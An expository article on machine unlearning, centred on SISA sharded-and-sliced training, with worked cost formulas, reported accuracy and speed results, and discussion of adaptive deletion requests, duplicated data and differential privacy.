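# Machine unlearning by sharded training, and whether a claim of unlearning can be audited

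## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set. It might be the photographs of a customer who has closed an account, or false examples that an attacker slipped into the training data of a malware detector. Deleting these files does not change a model that has already been trained on them.

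The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* described systems that could forget a piece of data along with everything computed from it. Their motive was partly legal, as Europe's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has since given people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still debated.

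Two papers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, applied the idea to neural networks and examined whether the result could be checked. Hengrui Jia and Nicolas Papernot worked on both. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA, which splits the training data so that a deletion requires retraining only a small part of the system. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argued that a provider cannot prove a deletion from the resulting model alone.

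### Why the influence outlasts the record

A database stores each record separately, so an operator can find and erase it. Removing data from some simple models is nearly as easy. A naive Bayes spam filter stores little more than the number of spam messages in its training data and how many of those contained each word. If 40 of 200 spam messages contained "prize", the filter estimates the probability of that word in spam as 40/200. To remove one of those 40 messages, the operator subtracts one from each count and gets 39/199, the same result as recounting without it. Cao and Yang built their method on this idea, rewriting learning algorithms to depend on the data only through a few sums. For one malware detector, Zozzle, unlearning took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

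Neural networks are much harder. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training consists of nudging those weights over and over. The usual procedure is minibatch gradient descent. At each step the training program draws a small group of examples, the minibatch, and uses a loss function to measure how badly the current model does on them. It then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a little the other way:

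$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla_w L\big(M_{w_t}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $b$ for the number of examples in the minibatch, $M_{w_t}(x_i)$ for the model's prediction on example $x_i$, and $y_i$ for the correct answer. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The $w_t$ inside the sum makes unlearning difficult because each gradient depends on the current weights, and therefore on every earlier minibatch. For example, a toy model might have a single weight that starts at 0, a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.5. Training on $x=4$ moves the weight to 2, and then training on $x=8$ moves it to 5. Subtracting the 2 that the first example contributed leaves a weight of 3, but training on $x=8$ alone would have given 4. The results differ because the first example also changed the second update, which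 added 3 to the weight when starting from 2 but would have added 4 when starting from 0.

The order of the training examples also matters. If the same two examples are used in reverse, the weight ends at 4 instead of 5. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in language models. They trained copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied an identical unlearning procedure to each. The resulting loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% between orders.

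Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much of a trace one document leaves in a large model. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, and reran one stage of its training, which consists of 23,852 updates on roughly two million tokens (word fragments) each. They inserted 7,814 documents, choosing each by coin flip from a matched pair, and compared the result with the original run, which had otherwise identical data. A single exposure to a new document raised the probability that the model gave to each of the document's tokens by about 2% on average, relative to the held-out partner. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end of the stage. The trace faded but didn't disappear, and 89% of the average effect survived the later training that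 turned the model into an assistant.

The model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers that the researchers had held out, and this increase was larger than the extra gain for the papers they had inserted. Deleting the inserted files afterwards would leave behind a change that partly concerns other texts and has no obvious location in the weights.

### Retraining as the reference point

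The surest way to remove data from a model is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the remaining data. The forget set cannot affect the new weights because it is never used in training. But Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) noted in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that a modern deep-learning model might take several weeks and millions of dollars to train, and deletion requests can keep arriving. Even so, the field judges unlearning by whether it produces what retraining would have produced.

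That is not a single model, however. Training usually starts from random weights, draws its minibatches at random and often runs on parallel processors whose timing varies, so two runs on the same data end in different places. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions over models. Write $D$ for the data that stays, $d$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Their definition requires that, for every set $E$ of possible models,

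$$\Pr\big[\,U(A(D\cup d),\,D,\,d)\in E\,\big] \;=\; \Pr\big[\,A(D)\in E\,\big]$$

Models that learned from $d$ and then unlearned it must have the same distribution as models that never had $d$ in their training data.

The 2019 definition is stricter than the original standard. Cao and Yang checked whether the unlearned and retrained systems gave the same predictions, and they accepted agreement with any one of the models that retraining could produce. A procedure that always returned the same one of those models would meet their standard but fail the 2019 definition.

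The definition is thus a standard for procedures, and inspecting a single set of weights can't show whether it was met. Bourtoule and colleagues note that the same data can lead to different weights, and that different data can lead to the same weights. In the toy model, for example, training on 8 and then 4 gives the same weight, 4, as training on 8 alone.

Unlearning, on the retraining standard, removes only the knowledge that the model owed to the forget set in particular, which is less than the word "forgetting" suggests. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a model that has never trained on an example may still get it right by generalising from others. If one ordinary cat photograph is deleted out of thousands, the retrained model will very probably still recognise the cat. But if the deleted photograph was mislabelled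 "chair", the retrained model will stop calling it a chair, since nothing else in the data supports that label. Researchers measure this difference with a memorization score, which is the probability that the model gives an example's training label when the example was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was not. The score is near zero for the ordinary cat photograph and high for the mislabelled one.

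Methods that satisfy the equation above perform exact unlearning, usually by retraining the whole model or, as in SISA, one part of it. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, aiming to come close to what retraining would have produced. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define this closeness as a distance of at most a tolerance $\tau$ between the two distributions. They allow several measures of distance, over weights or behaviour, as long as the comparison is with a model retrained without the forget set. In their view, a method that merely stops a model from giving certain answers should not be called unlearning.

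### Why differential privacy is not enough

Differential privacy might seem to make all this unnecessary. It is a property of a training procedure that limits, in advance, how much any single record can affect the model. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $E$ of models, it requires

$$\Pr[A(D)\in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in E] + \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are numbers that the developer fixes beforehand. Smaller values mean stronger privacy. If every record's influence is small from the start, why go to the trouble of removing it?

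Bourtoule and colleagues reply that exact unlearning requires a removed record to have no influence, not even a small one. The developer can't meet this requirement by setting both numbers to zero, because the model would then learn nothing from its data. Swapping one record for another would leave the distribution of models unchanged, and repeated swaps can turn the dataset into any other of the same size, so every dataset of that size would produce the same distribution.

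Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, gives an idea of the bounds developers can reach in practice. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, a given outcome of training could be up to 7.4 times as likely with a particular sequence as without it, ignoring the tiny $\delta$. The guarantee counts repeated copies of a sequence as separate records, so it is weaker for text that occurs many times. The team found no memorized training text in its tests, but private training made the model less accurate. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, against 40% for a non-private Google model of similar size.

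*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) notes that differentially private training already satisfies an approximate unlearning guarantee, though often with a large loss of performance. A provider who trained this way could answer a deletion request by leaving the model unchanged, because it would still be within the stated bound of a retrained one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large an $\varepsilon$, the parameter that sets the bound, one will tolerate.

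### Testing whether an example was in the training data

Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data, can sometimes detect leftover influence. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced a version that needs only the model's answers to queries, and showed that it worked on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. They were worried about privacy. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data can reveal that the person has the disease.

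Membership inference relies on models often behaving differently on examples they trained on, for instance by predicting them with more confidence. To measure this difference, the tester trains "shadow models" on known data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a comparison of two hypotheses, that the model trained on the example and that it did not. The tester trains some shadow models with the example and others without it, then checks which group's typical loss on the example better matches the loss of the model under test. This is close to the comparison in the definition of unlearning, but with each model reduced to one number. Researchers therefore also use membership inference to look for data that a provider says it has removed.

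A negative result is weak evidence of removal, though. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple test that guessed correctly 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. When they limited false alarms to one non-member in a thousand, it identified no members. Language models are even harder to test, partly because each example is such a small share of the training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models. Under typical training conditions, their attack still ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

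The OLMo experiment provides more direct evidence. Banaei and colleagues had a comparison model whose training data differed only in the inserted documents, and no outside tester would have such a model. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their main test caught 3.8% of the new documents that the model had trained on once. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of text caught 31.4%. Those documents had a clear effect on average, so most of them influenced the model, if only slightly, without the test detecting them.

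Bourtoule and colleagues asked how a provider, the party that trains the model, could remove data without fully retraining the model each time. They assumed an honest provider, one that really carries out the unlearning it claims. Thudi and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked how anyone else could know that the data had been removed. Their provider holds all the training data and every intermediate version of the model, and it wants to persuade a verifier, such as an auditor or a regulator, that it has unlearned data when it has left the model unchanged.

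## How SISA works and what a deletion costs

For an honest provider, the obstacle to exact unlearning is the amount of computation that retraining takes. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces this amount by organising the original training so that each example can affect only a small part of the system. A provider has to adopt SISA before the first deletion request arrives, because a model trained on all the data together has no smaller part to retrain separately.

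### Training on shards and slices

The provider shuffles the training data and splits it into $S$ disjoint shards of about equal size. It then trains a separate copy of the model on each shard. Bourtoule and colleagues call these copies constituent models. With 600,000 examples and 20 shards, each constituent model trains on 30,000 examples and never uses the other 570,000.

The constituent models are "isolated" in that they exchange no information during training. Ordinary distributed training spreads the data over several processors, but the processors share gradients, so every example affects the whole model. If constituent models shared gradients, deleting one example would mean retraining all of them. Isolation confines each example's influence to one constituent model, and the guarantee of exact unlearning depends on this.

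Bourtoule and colleagues assume that each example is in only one shard. A provider could put an example in several shards to give each constituent model more to learn from, but deleting it would then require retraining all the models trained on those shards.

The provider divides each shard into $R$ slices and trains that shard's model on slice 1, starting from random weights. It then saves the weights as a checkpoint, continues training on slices 1 and 2 together, saves another checkpoint, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard.

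Each stage includes the earlier slices because a neural network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned before. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a modified version of SISA, where the slices contained different classes of images and each stage repeated only a sample of the earlier slices. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 69.7% when each stage repeated 20% of the earlier data and 73.9% when it repeated 40%.

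Slicing also changes how many epochs, or passes through the data, the provider can afford. The early stages use only part of the shard, so their epochs are shorter. If training without slices takes $e'$ epochs, the same amount of computation with $R$ slices allows

$$e=\frac{2R}{R+1}\,e'$$

epochs in total. For example, 12 epochs on a whole shard take as much work as 20 epochs over five slices, with four epochs at each stage. After adjusting the epochs in this way, Bourtoule and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from slicing on two datasets. These were SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Purchase, which consists of shopping records. With too few epochs, heavily sliced models did worse, because they had spent much of their training on very little data.

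Sharding works with any kind of model, while slicing needs one that can continue learning from a saved state, as neural networks can. Slicing doesn't work with a decision tree because each split depends on all the data available when the tree is built, so adding a slice would mean rebuilding the tree.

### Deleting an example

Suppose a user asks the provider to delete an example in slice 4 of shard 7. The provider looks up the example's location, erases it from the stored data and loads the checkpoint saved for shard 7 before slice 4 was added. It then repeats the remaining training stages without the example and replaces the later checkpoints for this shard, because they still carry the example's influence. The other constituent models stay as they are. If the example had been in slice 1, the provider would have to retrain shard 7's model from random weights.

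This satisfies the definition of exact unlearning. The retrained constituent model has the same distribution as if the example had never been in its shard. The other models never depended on the example, provided it played no part in decisions such as which data went where. The comparison is with a SISA system trained from scratch on the remaining data, not with one large model trained on the same data, which would be a different system and often a more accurate one.

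### Combining the predictions

To make a prediction, the provider runs the input through all $S$ constituent models and combines their answers. The simplest rule is a majority vote, in which each model contributes its most probable class. Averaging the models' probabilities keeps more information. Suppose two models give "cat" 51% and "dog" 49%, and a third gives them 5% and 95%. The vote is two to one for "cat", but the average probability of "dog" is 64%.

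Combining the constituent models' predictions by a vote or an average adds nothing that must be unlearned, because neither method uses the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered a controller, an extra model that learns which constituent model is best for which input. It improved accuracy only modestly, and the provider would have to retrain the controller whenever someone deleted part of its training data. They decided that the improvement did not justify the retraining.

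However, using many models increases the computation needed for each prediction. According to Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, a SISA prediction takes $S$ times as much as a prediction from a single model. The provider does this extra computation for every query, even if no one requests a deletion. A service that answers millions of queries for each deletion request could therefore add more computation in prediction than it saves in retraining, unless the constituent models are smaller than the single model they replace.

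### Counting the examples to retrain

Bourtoule and colleagues measure the cost of a deletion by the number of examples the provider must retrain on. They confirmed on one graphics processor that training time grew in proportion to this number. They left out any speedup from training constituent models in parallel, since a provider could also spread full retraining over several machines.

Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $K$ the number of deletion requests, and assume that each request is equally likely to fall in any shard. If the provider handles requests one at a time, each of them means retraining one shard. The first request leaves $N/S-1$ examples in the affected shard. By the time of request $i$, earlier requests have removed another $(i-1)/S$ examples from that shard on average. Adding up all $K$ requests gives an expected cost of

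$$\Big(\frac{N}{S}+\frac{1}{2S}-1\Big)K-\frac{K^2}{2S}$$

This is very close to $KN/S$ unless $K$ is a sizeable fraction of $N$. With $N=600{,}000$, $S=20$ and $K=10$, the provider retrains on about 300,000 examples. Retraining a single large model after every request would take almost 6 million examples, about 20 times as many.

The provider could also collect the requests and handle them as a batch. Any particular shard escapes all $K$ requests with probability $(1-1/S)^K$, so the expected number of shards to retrain is $S\,(1-(1-1/S)^K)$. Each of them originally had $N/S$ examples, and the $K$ deleted ones are gone. The expected cost is therefore

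$$N\Big(1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{S}\Big)^K\Big)-K$$

In the same example, ten requests handled together affect about eight of the 20 shards, so the provider retrains on about 240,700 examples. This is less work than handling the requests one at a time, because some of them fall in the same shard. But a provider with a single model can also wait for ten requests and then retrain once, on 599,990 examples, so SISA's advantage over full retraining shrinks from a factor of 20 to about 2.5. The factor of 20 holds only for a provider that would otherwise retrain after every request.

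The advantage shrinks quickly as the batch grows:

| Requests in the batch | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Examples to retrain | Full retraining compared with SISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29,999 | 20 times as many |
| 10 | 8.0 | about 240,700 | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 12.8 | about 384,900 | 1.6 times |
| 40 | 17.4 | about 522,900 | 1.15 times |
| 60 | 19.1 | about 572,300 | 1.05 times |

With 60 requests, or $K=3S$, the saving is less than 5%. The saving is similar for other numbers of shards, because the chance that none of the $3S$ requests affects a given shard is always close to $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

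Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, tested SISA far beyond this point. With their three shards, the gain should almost vanish at around nine requests, but they deleted between 5% and 30% of the training data, which was hundreds or thousands of images. SISA then took about as long as full retraining, as the formula predicts. SISA also lost accuracy steadily as the shards shrank, while a single retrained model lost almost none.

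Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, which suggests roughly one request per million records, and conclude that SISA could handle far more requests than providers are likely to receive. But the saving depends on the number of requests per shard, and a fixed rate produces more requests as the dataset grows. At one per million, a dataset of 600,000 examples would produce less than one request, while a dataset of 600 million would produce 600. Handled as a single batch, those 600 requests would almost certainly affect all 20 shards, so a provider with that much data would need more shards or smaller batches. Using more shards is easier with a larger dataset, since each can still be large.

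### Why slicing helps less than it seems

Slicing reduces the work of retraining each affected shard. Suppose a shard has five slices, and measure the work of each training stage by the amount of data it uses. The five stages take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, or 15 in total. If the deleted example is in slice 5, the provider repeats only the last stage, which takes 5 units, a third of the work of retraining the whole shard. With $R$ slices, this best case reduces the work by a factor of $(R+1)/2$.

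The average is much less impressive. Depending on whether the example is in slice 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the provider has to repeat 15, 14, 12, 9 or 5 units of work. The average is 11 units, which makes retraining about 1.36 times faster. For any number of slices, and with $D=N/S$ for the size of the shard, the expected cost of one deletion is

$$e'D\Big(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3R}\Big)$$

where $e'D$ is the cost of retraining the shard without slices. However large $R$ becomes, the provider still has to do at least two thirds of the work on average, so the average gain can't exceed a factor of 1.5. The last stages use nearly the whole shard and are the most expensive, and almost every deletion requires repeating them. With 50 slices, the best case is 25.5 times faster, but the average is only about 1.49 times.

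Several deletions in the same shard reduce the gain further, because the provider must retrain from the earliest affected slice. Five slices save 27% of the work on average for a single deletion, but only 8% for three deletions in one shard.

Slicing requires storing up to $S\times R$ checkpoints. In *IDSISA*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) needed about 4.5 gigabytes for the checkpoints of ResNet-18, an image model with about 11 million weights, using ten shards and ten slices. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that storage is cheap compared with retraining. At the time, Google charged at least 25 cents an hour for a graphics processor and 2.6 cents per gigabyte per month for storage, so storing 4.5 gigabytes would have cost about 12 cents a month. However, storage grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the provider pays for it continuously.

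### Speed and accuracy in the original experiments

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the full method with 20 shards and 50 slices. In each case they deleted a batch of about 0.003% of the dataset and compared the number of examples to retrain with the number for a single model. The results for two simple tasks and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were:

| Dataset | Examples | Classes | Requests | Speed-up | Accuracy loss |
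|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 250,000 | 2 | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 604,833 | 10 | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-ranked classes. By the batch formula, sharding alone would give speed-ups of about 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2, so the rest of the speed-up came from slicing. The gain is smallest for ImageNet because the same percentage of a larger dataset means more deletion requests, while the number of shards stayed at 20.

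ImageNet also lost by far the most accuracy, although it has the most examples. Its examples are spread over 1,000 classes, so each shard has only about 64 per class, compared with about 3,000 for SVHN. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they reduced the number of examples per class. Even the simple tasks lost more than five points when the number of shards rose well above 20.

Combining the constituent models recovers only some of this loss. Ensembles usually work best when their members differ in design and make different mistakes, but SISA's constituent models share the same architecture and training settings. The method of combining them made a noticeable difference on ImageNet but hardly any on Purchase and SVHN. On ImageNet, the single model had a top-5 accuracy of 92.87%, and SISA lost an average of 16.14 points with majority voting and 11.77 points with averaged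 probabilities.

Instead of training all the constituent models, a provider could train a single model on one twentieth of the data and discard the rest. In the worked example, only one request in 20 would then require any retraining, and ten separate requests would require retraining on about 15,000 examples instead of 300,000. SISA requires more retraining but uses all the data, and it was consistently more accurate than this alternative in experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues.

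Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the accuracy problem considerably with transfer learning, which adapts a model already trained on other data to a new task. They started every constituent model from one trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With ten shards, the gap to a single adapted model was about 4 points in ordinary accuracy and less than 1 point in top-5 accuracy. Each shard had no more than 60 examples per class, about as few as in the ImageNet experiment, but the constituent models didn't have to learn basic visual features from them. Sharding reduces retraining only when the deleted data was used for the adaptation, because deleting an image from the original ImageNet training would affect every constituent model.

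### Later measurements

Later experiments support the conclusion that using a few large shards reduces accuracy only slightly. Before any deletions, Jasiorski and colleagues measured losses of 0.07 points on MNIST's handwritten digits, 0.64 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 points on a set of animal faces. They used only three shards, and started from pretrained models for CIFAR-10 and the animal faces.

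With a small dataset, adding a few more shards can greatly reduce accuracy. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer...*, trained models to locate electrical faults from simulated current measurements. Retraining took 445.4 seconds for a single model, 221.8 seconds with two shards and 112.2 seconds with four, almost exactly in proportion to shard size. Accuracy fell from 99.78% for the single model to 99.05% with two shards and 84.39% with four. The data covered only 48 fault conditions, so each of the four shards had just 12. Liu and colleagues also grouped faults of similar severity together, which probably made the loss worse because each constituent model was trained on a narrower range of cases than it would have been with random shards.

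Tavory and colleagues used up to 200 shards and lost much less accuracy. On Covertype, a dataset of about 581,000 records for predicting forest type, accuracy fell from 71.99% with five shards to 70.60% with 200. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it fell from 80.73% to 78.56%. These results are more favourable than a provider should normally expect, because the constituent models were small classifiers that used fixed, precomputed features, and every shard included the same 0.5% of the data. This shared portion matters most when the shards are small, and deleting an example from it would affect every constituent model.

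The reported timings show that the number of examples in a shard is only a rough guide to how long retraining takes. Going from five shards to 200 makes each shard 40 times smaller. Retraining a shard became about 130 times faster on Covertype, from 3.379 to 0.0256 seconds, but only about five times faster on Adult, a smaller dataset, of census records.

According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, using fewer shards usually reduces training computation and storage but increases the computation needed for each deletion. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) found an exception when it applied SISA to a malware detector trained by reinforcement learning. Training the whole system took 83 seconds with five shards and 326 seconds with 20. In most configurations, retraining a single shard took about six seconds regardless of its size, so adding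 shards lengthened the initial training without making deletions faster. A provider would therefore have to time its own training procedure before relying on a speed-up estimated by counting examples.

### Grouping the data that people are likely to delete

The formulas above assume that every example is equally likely to be deleted. But a provider may know that some groups of users request deletion more often than others. If it distributes their data randomly, every shard will contain some of it, and a small batch of requests can affect most shards. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore proposed distribution-aware sharding, which assigns each example to a shard based on its estimated probability of deletion.

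Their algorithm sorts the examples by this probability and fills each shard in turn until its expected number of requests reaches a fixed limit. Examples that people are unlikely to delete therefore end up in larger shards than those they are likely to delete.

"Machine Unlearning" tests sharding by deletion probability on SVHN, treating the data as if it came from three countries. The first country supplied 77% of the data, and each of its examples had a 3 in a million chance of deletion. The second supplied 13%, with a chance of 6 in a million, and the third supplied 10%, with a chance of 30 in a million. The algorithm produced 19 shards. It reduced the average number of examples to retrain, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for equal shards. Majority voting may be partly responsible for the lower accuracy, since it gives models trained on small shards the same weight as models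 trained on large ones.

The cost model gives some reason to doubt the saving. If every shard has the same expected number of requests, a request is equally likely to fall in any of them, and the average shard still has $N/S$ examples. The expected cost of a request is therefore the same as with $S$ equal shards. To save work, the provider has to make the high-risk shards smaller than the others and still let them receive more requests. In the three-country example, the country with 10% of the data accounts for about half of the requests. If the provider divided that country's data among five shards and everything else among 15, an average request would mean retraining on about 4% of the data, compared with 5% for 20 equal shards.

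S K and colleagues instead tried to group examples that people were likely to delete at the same time. In their experiments, a single request could cover many examples, and with ten random shards it typically affected eight or nine shards. Their grouping reduced this to between two and five. This reduction depends on the provider correctly predicting, before training, which data people will delete.

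Grouping people in this way could also make a model less fair. Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot (2020), in *Teaching Machines to Unlearn*, point out that the users most likely to request deletion may belong to marginalised groups. People whom a model already serves badly have more reason to withdraw their data. If the provider concentrates a group's data in a few small shards, most constituent models will learn little about that group, and the rest will have less data about it after each deletion.

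## When retraining one shard is enough

SISA is meant to unlearn an example exactly by confining its influence to one constituent model and retraining that model without it. This assumes that the choice of what to delete is independent of how the provider divided the data, and that the example left no trace outside its shard, but neither assumption always holds.

### Requests that depend on the model

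SISA randomly divides the data once, and a deletion leaves the rest of that division in place. Retraining from scratch would divide the remaining data again. Both give the same distribution of models if people choose what to delete independently of the division, because the remaining examples are still randomly divided. But people may request deletion because of something learned from the model, which depends partly on the division. Researchers call such requests adaptive. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, who then ask the provider to delete their records.

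Gupta and colleagues proved that adaptive requests can break the guarantee completely. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of each of 300 examples, and the provider randomly divides the 600 records among three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for any example in its shard and "don't know" for the rest. The majority vote is therefore right only when an example's two copies are in different shards, which happens for about 200 of the 300.

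Now someone queries the system and requests deletion of every example it labels correctly. The provider removes both copies of each and retrains exactly as SISA prescribes. About 100 examples remain, all with both copies in the same shard, so the right label always loses by one vote to two and accuracy on the remaining data is zero. If the provider had divided the remaining 200 records into new shards, the system would have labelled about 67 of the 100 examples correctly.

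The new lookup tables contain none of the deleted records. But the earlier system that used those records determined which examples stayed, and the old division of the data still reflects that selection.

The proof relies on duplicates and an unusual kind of model, so Gupta and colleagues also attacked ordinary SISA, using image classifiers with two and six shards. The attacker could query each constituent model separately. Neural networks tend to be most confident about examples they trained on, so the attacker could guess which shard held each example. The attacker then requested the deletion of everything that seemed to be in half of the shards. After full retraining, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the others half of the time. With SISA, the frequency was measurably different, so the guarantee failed. This attack deletes about half of the training data, far more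 than a provider would normally have to delete.

Their repair is to hide the division. The provider publishes only the combined predictions and adds random noise to them, so that they satisfy differential privacy with respect to the provider's own random choices, such as which examples went into which shard. Requests based on these predictions are then nearly independent of the division. For $S$ shards and every set $E$ of models, Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the requests,

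$$\Pr[\text{unlearned}\in E]\le e^{\alpha}\Pr[\text{retrained}\in E]+\beta,\qquad \alpha=O\big(\varepsilon^2 S+S\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the privacy parameters of all the published predictions together, and $\beta$ is a small allowance for failure. Since $\alpha$ is not zero, the repaired system performs approximate unlearning, not exact unlearning.

It also requires the provider to draw each shard independently, so with 20 shards about 36% of the examples would end up in none of them. Each prediction uses up some of the privacy allowance, and when it runs out the provider has to divide the data again and retrain every model. If $\varepsilon'$ is the privacy loss per prediction, the allowance lasts for about $\varepsilon^2/(8\varepsilon'^2\ln(1/\delta))$ predictions. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the largest value the theorem allows, $\delta=10^{-6}$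 and $\varepsilon'=0.001$, that is about 2,260 predictions. With such a small $\varepsilon'$, 20 constituent models would be almost useless, because under one standard way of adding noise to a vote between two classes, a unanimous choice would win only 50.25% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds will not give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. They also found that adding much less noise to the gradients during training stopped their own attack with only a modest loss of accuracy, though a better attack might still succeed.

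### Copies and other traces

Retraining one shard can't remove an influence that reached the model by another route. If a person's photograph is in shard 3 and a copy is in shard 7, retraining the model for shard 3 leaves the copy's effect in place. Full retraining would also leave it in place if the provider had deleted only the file in shard 3. The provider would have unlearned that file exactly, but the photograph would still be in the training data.

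*Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit duplicated data. The attacker adds copies of another person's data to a public dataset, waits for a provider to train on it, and then asks the provider to delete the copies. The originals remain, so a test will probably still detect the data's influence, and the attacker can accuse an honest provider of cheating. Providers can search for exact duplicates before training, but Ye and colleagues also made altered copies that escaped such searches.

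Duplicates also make deletion with SISA slower. Ten copies scattered at random over 20 shards affect about eight shards, the same number as ten unrelated deletion requests would. A provider that finds the copies before training can avoid this by putting them in the same shard.

Copies are harder to find in text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of these passages and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted text that only partly matched a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the passages that models could still complete after retraining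 had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others were simply predictable, such as counting sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B with 1,000 memorized passages, and the retrained model could still complete a significant fraction of them. A provider that searches its shards only for exact copies of the text it was asked to delete could therefore miss much of the other text that lets the model reproduce it.

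Researchers disagree about whether the provider should also remove paraphrases and other similar data. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted single images from the training data of image classifiers, retrained from scratch and tried to reconstruct the deleted images from the new models. They failed when the data had contained nothing similar, but came close when altered versions of the image remained. Xu and colleagues conclude that even full retraining can fall short of the definition of unlearning. Full retraining can't fall short of a definition that uses it as the standard, but the experiment does show that deleting one record may not achieve what the person wanted. *WaterDrum* (2025), which proposes a way to measure unlearning in language models, holds that similar data left in the training set should keep its influence.

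I think this depends on the purpose of the deletion.

A newspaper that withdraws an article has no claim on another newspaper's independent report of the same event, so the provider can reasonably keep the second report. A patient who wants a diagnosis forgotten gains little if a paraphrase of the medical record stays in the data. In both cases, someone has to decide what belongs in the forget set before SISA can remove it.

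The forget set could be very large for widely repeated information. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested approximate unlearning on the claims of scientific papers. Claims from highly cited papers were harder to remove, possibly because many later texts repeat them. If that explanation is right, SISA would offer little advantage for such claims. If 60 texts repeating a claim were scattered at random over 20 shards, about 19 shards would need retraining.

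Deleted data can also influence the constituent models through a pretrained model that they all start from, and retraining one shard from that same model doesn't remove this influence. Bourtoule and colleagues have in mind a base model trained on public data, but the same photograph can be on a public website and in the provider's database. To rule this out, the provider has to know what data the base model was trained on, which may be difficult if another company made it.

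A deleted example can also influence the models more subtly, through hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. If a provider chose these by experimenting on the entire dataset and keeps them after the deletion, every constituent model still depends slightly on the deleted example. The effect is limited, since a choice among 16 settings can convey at most four bits of information about the whole dataset. Bourtoule and colleagues compare SISA with retraining under unchanged hyperparameters, so their definition doesn't count this influence. A stricter provider could choose the settings using only data that nobody can ask it to delete.

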